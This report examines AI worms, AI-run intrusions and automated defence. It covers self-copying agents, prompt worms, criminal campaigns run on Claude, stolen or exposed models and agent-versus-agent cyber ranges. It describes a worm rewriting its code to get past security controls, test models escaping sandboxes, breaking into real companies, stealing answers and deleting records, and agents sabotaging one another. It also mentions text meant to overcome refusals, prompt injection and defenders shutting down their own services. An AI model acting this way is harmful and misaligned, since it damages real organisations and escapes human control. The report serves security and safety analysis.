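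Researchers planted the flaws in both experiments, but this weakens the Toronto result less because its flaws were realistic. Eleven came from the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have actually exploited, and others were familiar mistakes such as leaving a default password in place. Their density was unrealistic, however. Every machine had at least one flaw, whereas a real worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter. Guan and colleagues also cite some evidence from a real network. In work by Lin and colleagues (2026), an AI agent called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live organisation's systems, though it used large commercial models and did not copy itself.

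The lack of defenders is harder to dismiss. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues also cite a 2025 assessment by Chen and colleagues in which none of 17 models completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences, though those models are now well behind the best. But the researchers also deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. It took about five days to reach half the network and left obvious traces, which would have given a competent security team time to react. Because the network had no defenders and the worm had no means of hiding, the experiment cannot show how long such a worm would last in a company that was watching for it.

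The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, even though it had no instructions to improve itself. In some cases it did this to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers cite this behaviour as a reason for keeping all their containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them.

### What another victim costs the attacker

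Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm would change the economics of hacking. A skilled team can adapt an attack to one organisation, but every additional victim takes more of its time, so it concentrates on valuable targets. An ordinary worm spreads to new machines at almost no cost but cannot adapt. An AI worm could adapt its attack to each victim, and because it would use stolen computing power to plan its attacks, each additional victim would cost the attacker nothing.

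Suppose it costs *F* to build and start an attack, and *c* for each of *n* victims. The average cost per victim is *F*/*n* + *c*. For a human team, *c* includes many hours of skilled work, and the average can never fall below *c*. If *c* is zero, the average keeps falling as the worm spreads. Even a machine with nothing worth stealing then becomes worth attacking. Guan and colleagues explain in their answers to common questions that it can serve as a base for the next attack.

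The logic is sound, but the seven-day runs did not demonstrate it, because the researchers supplied the computing power. Stolen computing also saves less than the word "zero" implies. Air and colleagues give figures of $1 to $2 an hour for a rented processor and 30 to 60 minutes per attempt. At those rates, a copy would cost roughly $1.50 to $6 if one attempt in three succeeded, at least against targets as easy as theirs. That would deter few attackers. Most of the saving comes from replacing the human experts, which attackers could also do with rented computing.

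The greater advantage of stolen processors is that nobody can switch them off by closing an account. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using paid AI services, even though a real worm might find access keys for such services on its victims' machines. They cite a 2026 flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, that let attackers steal these keys. A worm with stolen keys could use a more capable model than it could carry, but the company providing that model could cut it off.

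The worm would also need to find enough graphics processors it could hijack. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years, and that most of them could run the model used in their experiments. The estimate does not show how many of these a worm could reach. According to Air and colleagues, only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have suitable processors. A worm that ran out of suitable processors could still copy itself to ordinary machines, but those copies would need a connection to an infected machine that had one.

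### Could the model run on a television box?

Cheap household devices are far more numerous than data-centre processors, and many are badly protected. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic investigated whether an AI worm could run on these devices, and released their results on 12 October 2026 under the title *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

One of their experiments tested only the hardware. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a model with 26 billion parameters among them, since no single box had enough memory for it. The model worked, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that it produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes about 43 minutes. The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times for each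 target. If each query required 1,000 tokens, 200 queries would take the boxes about six days.

Smaller models can run on a single device. Zhou and Freeman report that a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. But very small models make elementary mistakes. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the inexpensive computer that controls the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

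*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate experiment on a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Starting from one computer, a worm had to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence. The models small enough for household devices were therefore not yet capable enough to spread this way, and GLM-5.2 was much larger. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge in the paper that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

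Small models improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later generations. A worm could therefore improve as it spread, without anyone retraining it.

The researchers also made the break-in trivial by letting the imitation devices accept connections without a password, so they describe their results as an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, made the same point more harshly and also objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents and told them to spread. He is right about the password, because such a test measures copying and installation and provides almost no evidence about getting into a device whose owner has protected it. His objection about the instructions matters only to whether a model would spread on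 its own initiative, since anyone deliberately releasing a worm would also launch it and tell it to spread.

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary malware has spread across insecure devices for years. According to Zhou and Freeman, AI would add the ability to work out how to use an unfamiliar device. They expect an AI worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be difficult to remove because it would have no central point to shut off.

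They forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026, and that small self-copying systems may be possible soon afterwards. As of early December 2026, the forecast is not yet due. It is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because a small model could match GLM-5.2 on this test without getting past a password.

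Qwen3.6-27B, which falls under Zhou and Freeman's 30-billion-parameter limit for a small model, had already copied itself between countries in May, but under easier conditions than those in the forecast. It used data-centre processors, for which the necessary software is readily available, and it failed two times out of three in the main Palisade tests. Setting itself up on one unfamiliar household device after another would be harder for the model and leave it with much weaker hardware.

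### Prompt worms need no model of their own

A prompt worm can spread without moving or running a model of its own. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one that spread among AI email assistants. The hostile text arrived in an email, an assistant later retrieved it as background for another message, and the assistant's reply carried the text to the next person's assistant. The recipients' assistants supplied the computing power and the mailbox access.

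Most of the obstacles in the other experiments therefore don't apply. A prompt worm needs no graphics processor, and its text is tiny compared with a 119-gigabyte model. But it can only spread where people use susceptible agents, and it can only do what those agents have permission to do, so an assistant that can read messages but not send them can't pass it on.

The two kinds of worm also fail for different reasons. The Toronto worm had its own model, so it could plan another attack when one failed, while a prompt worm depends on somebody else's model following its instructions each time. The company that runs an email assistant can change the model or filter its messages for every customer at once, which might stop the worm quickly. That is harder with a program like OpenClaw, because thousands of owners would each have to install the update.

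## What have attackers released so far?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI worm spreading outside a laboratory. But attackers are increasingly giving their work to AI agents. In the most automated attack known in 2025, people still approved the important steps. A year later, researchers captured the instructions for an agent meant to carry out up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

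### A worm and an AI-run attack in September 2025

Shai-Hulud was a real worm, but AI played little or no part in it. It appeared in September 2025 on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm collected the passwords and access keys on that computer and posted them publicly. It then used the developer's npm key to publish infected versions of the developer's other packages. As more people installed those, the worm spread without further action by its author, whose identity was unknown. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages, and a second version of the worm spread that November.

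Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that the author had used a language model to write part of the code, because it contained the kind of comments and emoji that models tend to add. This is weak evidence, since people write such comments too. Even if Unit 42 was right, the model had no role after the release. The worm followed the same fixed steps on every machine, so it resembles WannaCry more than an AI worm.

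In the same month, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which an AI agent made many of the decisions but did not spread by itself. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002 and believed that the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The agent explored networks, broke in, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, though the victims included government bodies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November without estimating the damage.

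Some security researchers doubted the disclosure because Anthropic had not published the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that would let defenders look for the same attacker in their own systems. Outsiders couldn't check its account, and the company had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful. Other critics found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much out of a model that often frustrated ordinary users. Anthropic's account partly supported them, because Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

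The complaint about missing evidence was fair, and it is a good reason to distrust the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which only Anthropic could measure. It casts less doubt on the claim that an agent did most of the work, because other companies have since caught attackers running agents in much the same way.

### What banned users asked Claude to do

GTG-1002 was unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 of the 832 (67 per cent) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. An AI worm would have to do this repeatedly without help.

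The three authors, who work for Anthropic, gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the parts are added rather than multiplied, someone who built working malware can score highly even if no victim is known. The scores therefore do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

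The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their scoring also gives extra weight to activity inside a victim's network, so part of the increase comes from a change in what people asked for. Requests for help building tools fell by 12 per cent, while requests for help finding user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent. These modest changes show attackers starting to use AI during break-ins as well as beforehand.

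The attackers' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because it built software around the model that let the agent go from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions. Using an agent did not in itself set an attacker apart, since 80 per cent of the banned users had misused Claude Code.

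Skill still seems to matter. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, which draws on records of AI conversations that attackers had left on computers, reports that novices got past the models' safeguards but used the models to put together faulty malware. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because unskilled people can now attempt things that used to require an expert, but Anthropic's scores do not measure how often they succeed.

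### AI-made exploits and unattended attacks

In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which abuses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The group also described automated attacks on an industrial scale. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, a news summary of the group's study, concluded that the next models might exploit flaws faster than security teams can install patches.

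Halstead and Righetti had identified the need for powerful exploits as the main obstacle to releasing a worm, so an exploit made with AI makes such a release more likely. But attackers can develop an exploit with AI and then run the attack entirely by hand, so the Google case is not evidence of an unattended attack.

There is better evidence of unattended work in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, even had agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Four other cases show how the work was divided:

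| Attacker | What AI did | What people did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran programs, extracted data | Set general goals and demanded payment | Data from about 200 customers of one software company; over a terabyte from another firm |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched for flaws, built exploits and surveyed foreign government networks around the clock | Built the system and took part in break-ins | Student data, citizens' records and access to a retailer's live systems |
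| Russian-speaking criminal | Tested live websites and exploited their flaws without supervision | Set the targets and scope | Access keys stolen from one AI supplier; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| French-speaking activist working alone | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and helped develop an exploit | Chose political targets and directed the agents | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

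The Chinese-speaking group's agents kept looking for flaws while its members were away, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. Some of these flaws may not be real, but the group also had working exploits for several kinds of equipment. It had automated the research more thoroughly than the break-ins, in which its members still took part. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, but the original report describes several operators, two of whom were undergraduates.

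The Russian-speaking attacker went further by letting agents exploit flaws in live systems without supervision. This comes close to a deliberate release, though a person had chosen the agents' targets. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

Attackers let agents work unsupervised partly because it is faster. In one break-in, a ShinyHunters affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, the attackers went from one developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Both attacks would have been much slower if a person had needed to read and approve each step.

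Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they don't show what is typical. They also leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor them. Anthropic published technical traces for several cases, which it had not done for GTG-1002, so other defenders can check at least part of its account.

Security companies have found similar attacks from the victims' side. In July, Velasco (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover First Fully Agentic AI Ransomware Attack* that the security firm Sysdig had discovered a ransomware campaign driven by a language model. "Fully agentic" describes how the attack was carried out; a person may still have chosen the victim or started the agent.

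Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents developed nearly 80 malware components and more than 70 ways to avoid detection. The attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. The agents cut weeks of repeated testing to days, but the methods were not new. Sophos concludes that AI has changed the speed of attacks more than their basic steps, because intruders still have to get in, move around and take data out through channels that defenders can observe.

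### Agents that run on other people's models

An attacker who uses a commercial AI service risks losing the account. Some attackers avoid this by running their agents on someone else's account or model, a practice called LLMjacking. They steal the keys to a paying customer's account or find a model that its owner has left open to the internet. The victim pays for the computing and appears to be the source of the activity.

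Stolen keys can keep working long enough for a serious attack. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the French-speaking activist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month. An AI company can block a stolen key, but first it has to notice that someone other than the customer is using it.

A model running on its owner's server is harder to cut off because no AI company oversees it. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. Many of them probably run models too weak to plan an attack. But an attacker who loses access to one could move to another, and nobody could ask all the owners to shut theirs down at once.

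The first reported attack agents to use exposed models still showed signs of human control. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes attempts to run such agents in March 2026. In one, the attacker named a real target and then repeatedly told the agent to try again, which suggested that someone was steering it live. Zenity's sensors blocked the attack before it finished. On 12 June, Sysdig observed another attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. A month earlier, it had documented an agent that used one published vulnerability to get further into a victim's internal systems.

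The agent reported in October 2026 was designed to need much less supervision. The security company Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, attackers mistook it for a working model and sent it their agent's complete instructions. Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published their analysis on 21 October, and Poireault (2026) covered it the same day in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

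The instructions were for the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, install programs that mine cryptocurrency, and reinfect machines that had been cleaned. It could use about 74 tools and take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions also contained text intended to overcome a commercial model's refusals. The hijacked model's role was to plan the attack, and the mining was meant to take place on other victims' computers, although some accounts give the impression that the attackers hijacked AI models to mine cryptocurrency on them.

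How much the agent has done by itself is unknown. The honeypot recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so Symantec learned what the attackers wanted the agent to do, but not how well it did it. The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and similar probing, so they do not show that this agent was widespread. A day after the instructions arrived, a different address sent the honeypot a hidden script for installing mining software, apparently on servers that handle security cameras. That script is the most concrete sign of an intended victim, but Symantec reported no resulting damage.

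A model given these instructions might well fail long before step 100,000. But like the Toronto worm, it could keep trying after many failures, in this case because other people were paying for the model.

If it worked as designed, the agent would qualify as a deliberate release, because it could choose and attack new victims without a person approving them. It would not be an AI worm in the full sense, because it was instructed to install mining software on its victims rather than a copy of the model that planned the attacks. But if enough models are already running on the internet, attackers do not need to move a large model file or find a processor able to run it. Such an agent stops working if it cannot reach one of those models.

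### The accidental cases

AI models also attacked real organisations by accident in 2026, during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had been told they had no internet access but were connected because of a set-up mistake. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem* reports that OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. It also describes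 a break-in by a Meta model after a configuration error. None of these incidents was a deliberate release. Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards of its public products, and each worked alone on its assigned exercise. But the incidents show more clearly than most criminal cases that a current model can work against real systems for many hours without help, an ability that anyone planning a release would want.

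### Would anyone notice an AI worm?

*AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic considered AI worms "months away". *AI Malware*, by the security company Recorded Future, found no confirmed public case of malware running its own language model on victims' machines. That is reassuring only if someone would have noticed such a case. Recorded Future also warned that many announcements of the "first" AI malware describe demonstrations with little autonomy.

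A large, destructive AI worm is very unlikely to have spread without anyone reporting it. One that erased or encrypted files would draw attention as quickly as WannaCry did, even if investigators needed longer to work out that a language model was choosing its attacks.

A worm that carried its own open-weight model could be harder to notice and so last longer. Most of the cases so far came to light because the attackers used a company's AI service or tried to hijack a model that turned out to be a decoy, and this worm would do neither. It might also enter each machine in a different way, so its victims could easily mistake the break-ins for unrelated incidents. Anyone who checked an infected machine could find the model file and see the heavy processor use, but the owner of a rented server might not look for months.

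Anthropic's test incidents suggest that such delays are realistic. The company had complete records of what its models did, but its first search, which covered about 141,000 of them, missed a break-in from January 2026. The company found the break-in only in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious. The victims of a quiet AI worm would have no such records to search, so small outbreaks may have happened without anyone recognising them, although there is no evidence that any did.

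## What happens when attacking and defending AI systems meet?

The attacking AI system usually probes for a way in, the defending system detects and blocks it, the attacker tries another way, and the defender adjusts, after which the cycle repeats. Most of the evidence comes from contests and experiments. In these tests, defending systems have often stopped the attacker, but they have also shut down services they were supposed to protect and locked themselves out of their own machines.

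### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The first public contest between fully automated attack-and-defence systems took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had been preparing it since 2013. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, seven computer systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes. Nobody could help them once play began, and none of them used a language model.

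Each system had to find and patch flaws in the programs on its own server, keep those programs running well, and find flaws in its opponents' copies. A security blogger, fuzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, traced the scoring rule to the contest brochure:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

"Evaluation" was the credit for finding opponents' flaws. The organisers multiplied the three parts to score every program in every round, then added up the results. They included availability because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. A patch that stopped every attack but also stopped the program from running would score zero.

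Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it had stopped working for most of the final rounds. According to Computerworld, doing nothing can be a good strategy in such contests while other teams struggle with problems. Rubeus, a system from the defence company Raytheon, for example, slowed down after issuing a patch.

DARPA (2016) reported that Mayhem was also the first machine invited to compete against human teams in the hacking tournament at DEF CON, a security conference. It came last, though at times it was ahead of some of them. Mike Walker, who ran the DARPA programme, called its contest proof that defence at machine speed was possible. The contest proved this only on an isolated network, with purpose-built software that no business depended on.

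DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, did use language models. It ended in August 2025 and awarded $8.5 million to three teams, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. The systems found and patched flaws in open-source software but did not attack one another, so the contest did not test how a defence holds up when an opponent reacts to it.

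### Which parts of the cycle run without people

Agents can now do some of the work at every stage of attacking and defending. Attacking agents survey networks, try exploits and change their approach after a failure, as the Toronto worm did. Older security products compare activity with fixed rules and raise an alert when something matches. A defending agent can follow up the alert by fetching more records and checking whether other machines show the same signs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial assistants, including one from Microsoft, that sort suspicious emails and help respond to break-ins.

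Blocking is harder to automate because the best response depends on what the attacker will do next. If the defender isolates an infected machine at once, it limits the damage but reveals that it has noticed the intrusion. If it waits and watches, it may learn what the attacker wants but risks losing more machines. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) recommends that agents handle routine cases alone and refer ambiguous or high-impact decisions to people.

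In the last stage, the defender learns from the attack, usually without retraining a model. In the experiment described in *RvB* (2026), for example, the defending agent changes the software it protects while its model stays the same. An attacking agent first breaks into a web application and writes a report on how it did so. The defending agent uses the report to find the faulty code, patches it and checks that the application still works. If the repair fails, the defending agent gets up to three more tries.

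Checking that the application still works matters as much as patching it, because a defender can do serious harm by overreacting. Suppose a company receives a million logins a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate logins. Each day it flags 99 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate logins, so only about one alert in a hundred is real. If an agent automatically blocks everything the detector flags, it turns away thousands of customers every day. The attacker has no comparable problem, because it loses almost nothing when a login attempt fails.

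### Fifteen-minute matches

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured this problem in a 2025 study, also called *Cybersecurity AI* but separate from the one on levels of automation. They ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending a vulnerable machine and another attacking the opponents' identical machine. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

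Across the 46 team results, the defending agent patched at least one flaw in 54 per cent of cases, while the attacking agent gained access in 28 per cent. The defence's success rate was 24 per cent if success also required keeping the service fully available, and 15 per cent if it required keeping the opponent out as well. The sample is too small to show a real difference between the 24 and 28 per cent figures.

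The 54 per cent figure also makes the defenders look better than they were. They started with administrator access and needed to fix only one flaw, whereas the attackers started with only an address. Some defending agents changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke their own service. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully automatic.

This damage could lose a team the match. Twelve matches were draws. In 10 of the other 11, the two teams had earned the same number of points for attacking, and the team whose service had been available for longer won. Draws were also the most common result in the 20-minute matches between different models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025).

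### Larger networks and longer attacks

Fifteen minutes is too short for most break-ins that involve several machines, so *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used longer contests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks and defences. The researchers first measured how far an attacking agent using Claude Opus 4.6 got alone, then added defending agents.

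In one set of tests, the attacker had an hour to capture files placed on the machines. Without a defender, it captured all 6 files on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. A single agent guarding one machine made little difference. The attacker went through another machine with the same flaw and still captured 4 files on the small network and 18 to 21 on the larger one. When there was an agent on every machine, or one agent had administrator access to all of them, the attacker captured nothing on either network.

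On the larger network, however, the successful defenders did so by making every server unreachable. This looks like a perfect defence in the results because the tests counted only captured files. It would have scored zero under the Cyber Grand Challenge's rules, which also required services to stay available. A company that responded this way would have stopped the attack by shutting down its own operations.

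The researchers also used two more realistic networks, one imitating a technology company and the other imitating a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defending agent had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrator passwords, while the attacker had to discover the layout. Besides Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers tested alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware.

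| Network | Defending model | Length of attack | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Healthcare provider and agency | None | About 48 h over five sessions | All 15, plus one more found during the attack |
| Healthcare provider and agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
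| Healthcare provider and agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the Opus defender detected 6,192 attempts to guess passwords, blocked the attacker's address and changed all the users' passwords. But it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in its record of the defender's commands. The defence still tripled the time the attacker needed, which in a real company would have given people most of a working day to notice the attack.

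The alias2-mini defender noticed the same kind of attack after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. It then failed to change the passwords that mattered. Four hours in, it turned off password logins on its own machine without setting up another way to log in, and could do nothing for the rest of the test. The researchers had written the instructions for Opus and did not adapt them for the smaller model, which put it at a disadvantage.

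Opus did much better on the second network. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the next six hours looking for another way in. The smaller model also lost no machines, but its defence contributed little because it had put firewall rules on its own computer and was monitoring the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the organisations already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

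The comparison with the undefended network is also uneven, because the attacker there had about 48 hours. In its first session, which lasted just over four hours, it took over only 3 machines. The defended network lost none in a similar time, so the improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. Each combination of network and defender had only one run, so luck could explain part of any result. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for the company that supplied the two networks.

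Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say in their summary that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range leaves out the defences that failed, including the single guards and the smaller model on the company network. The detailed results support the narrower conclusion that a defending agent that knows the network and has time to prepare can stop or slow a capable attacker, but one overlooked password can undo much of the defender's work.

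### A conflict nobody ordered

AI agents can also end up fighting when nobody has planned an attack. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model on separate machines and asked each to rewrite a program on a shared fourth machine in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model they tested.

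All the models soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of the code they deployed as self-replicating malware. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access, and in some runs, all but one agent gave up.

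Other runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, removed their malicious code, left apologies in the project's files and asked for a person to decide. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

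The conflict required only that the agents have ordinary tasks that could not all succeed and enough access to interfere with one another. Many companies could create the same conditions by accident. For instance, a security agent might close an account that a maintenance agent needs, and the maintenance agent might then open another. This would look to the security agent much like an intruder trying to get back in.

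SecurityWeek's headline *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* is accurate, but the experiment it refers to provides little evidence about hostile releases. The agents already had permission to use the shared machine, so they did not have to break in. Anthropic does not describe the malware spreading beyond the test or carrying a copy of the model, as an AI worm would.

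The truces are no more reassuring about a real attack. The agents could agree to them because each had a legitimate task and a person could settle the disagreement. The agents were also copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier. An attacker's agent would have instructions that no defender could accept, and its operator would have no reason to let it stop.

### How GTG-20006 automated its half of the cycle

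The clearest real example of the cycle is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that had agents rebuild its malware. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the group's activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

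Having to replace tools that defenders have learned to recognise has always slowed spies down. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents. Some agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. If so, others changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected, then placed the new version on servers ready for use. According to Anthropic, people mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so new detection rules would not reach them.

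The share of time that malware goes undetected depends on how fast attackers and defenders work relative to each other. Suppose defenders need 10 days to recognise each new version, and the attacker needs 10 days to replace it once it is recognised. The malware then goes undetected half the time. If AI agents cut the replacement time to one hour, it goes undetected for 240 out of every 241 hours, or 99.6 per cent of the time. If defenders also cut their time to one hour, the share falls back to half. Defenders who don't speed up when attackers do will therefore miss the malware for more of the time, even if they make no mistakes.

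This calculation assumes that a rebuilt version looks entirely new to the defender, which may overstate the attacker's advantage. ReversingLabs, a security company, says it had identified and classified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic published its report, and credits methods that look at how a program behaves. The company sells such methods, so its account is not neutral, but the explanation makes sense because agents can change what a file looks like more easily than what the malware has to do, such as collecting passwords and sending them to its operator. The group's agents could also test new versions only against security products they had access to.

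Anthropic argues that this kind of automation shifts the burden back to defenders, though it says only that attackers could "in theory" now evade detections faster than defenders develop them. That caution is warranted because the company did not report how long each version of the malware survived. Anthropic was able to disrupt the operation because the agents ran on Claude.

### When a fast defence makes things worse

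An attacker who cannot get into a network may still be able to make its defences do damage. If a defending agent blocks every address that sends too many wrong passwords, the attacker can try to make the attempts appear to come from customers or staff. The agent then shuts out the people it is supposed to protect, and a faster agent shuts out more of them before anyone notices. None of these experiments measured how often this trick would work, but the agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment disguised their code as someone else's without being told to deceive.

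A defending agent is also a valuable target. It needs extensive access to do its job, and it has to read logs, emails and files that an attacker may have written. Hidden instructions in that material could make the agent act against its owner. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, has used this method against one AI supplier. Anthropic reports that the attacker fed malicious instructions to the supplier's automated testing system, which was not a security agent, and that the system then handed over its access keys for several AI services. A security agent may hold keys to an entire network, so hijacking one could give an attacker more access.

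Lazer and colleagues warn that attackers could also plant false information in an agent's long-term memory, where it might affect decisions long after the attack. When defences blocked the attacking agents on the cyber ranges, some targeted the defender's own machine until the researchers explicitly told them not to.

If many organisations rely on the same model for defence, a trick that fools one agent may fool the others. Copies of a model behave much more alike than people do. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Companies using the same defending agent might likewise all block the same legitimate service at the same time.

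People may have to approve actions they cannot check, which would weaken human approval as a safeguard. On the healthcare and government network, the monitoring system produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, or about 130 a minute, which is faster than anyone can read them. Li and Zhu suggest that the agent refer only ambiguous and high-impact decisions to people. That makes the number manageable, but those decisions take the longest to check. The person will probably rely on the agent's summary, which may be wrong if the attacker has tampered with the records behind it.

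Even an honest summary can leave out the fact that matters. If the defender on the company network had asked someone to approve its password changes, that person would probably have agreed, because changing the passwords was a sensible response. The defender would have had no reason to mention the factory-set password on the monitoring system, which was the danger.

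## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

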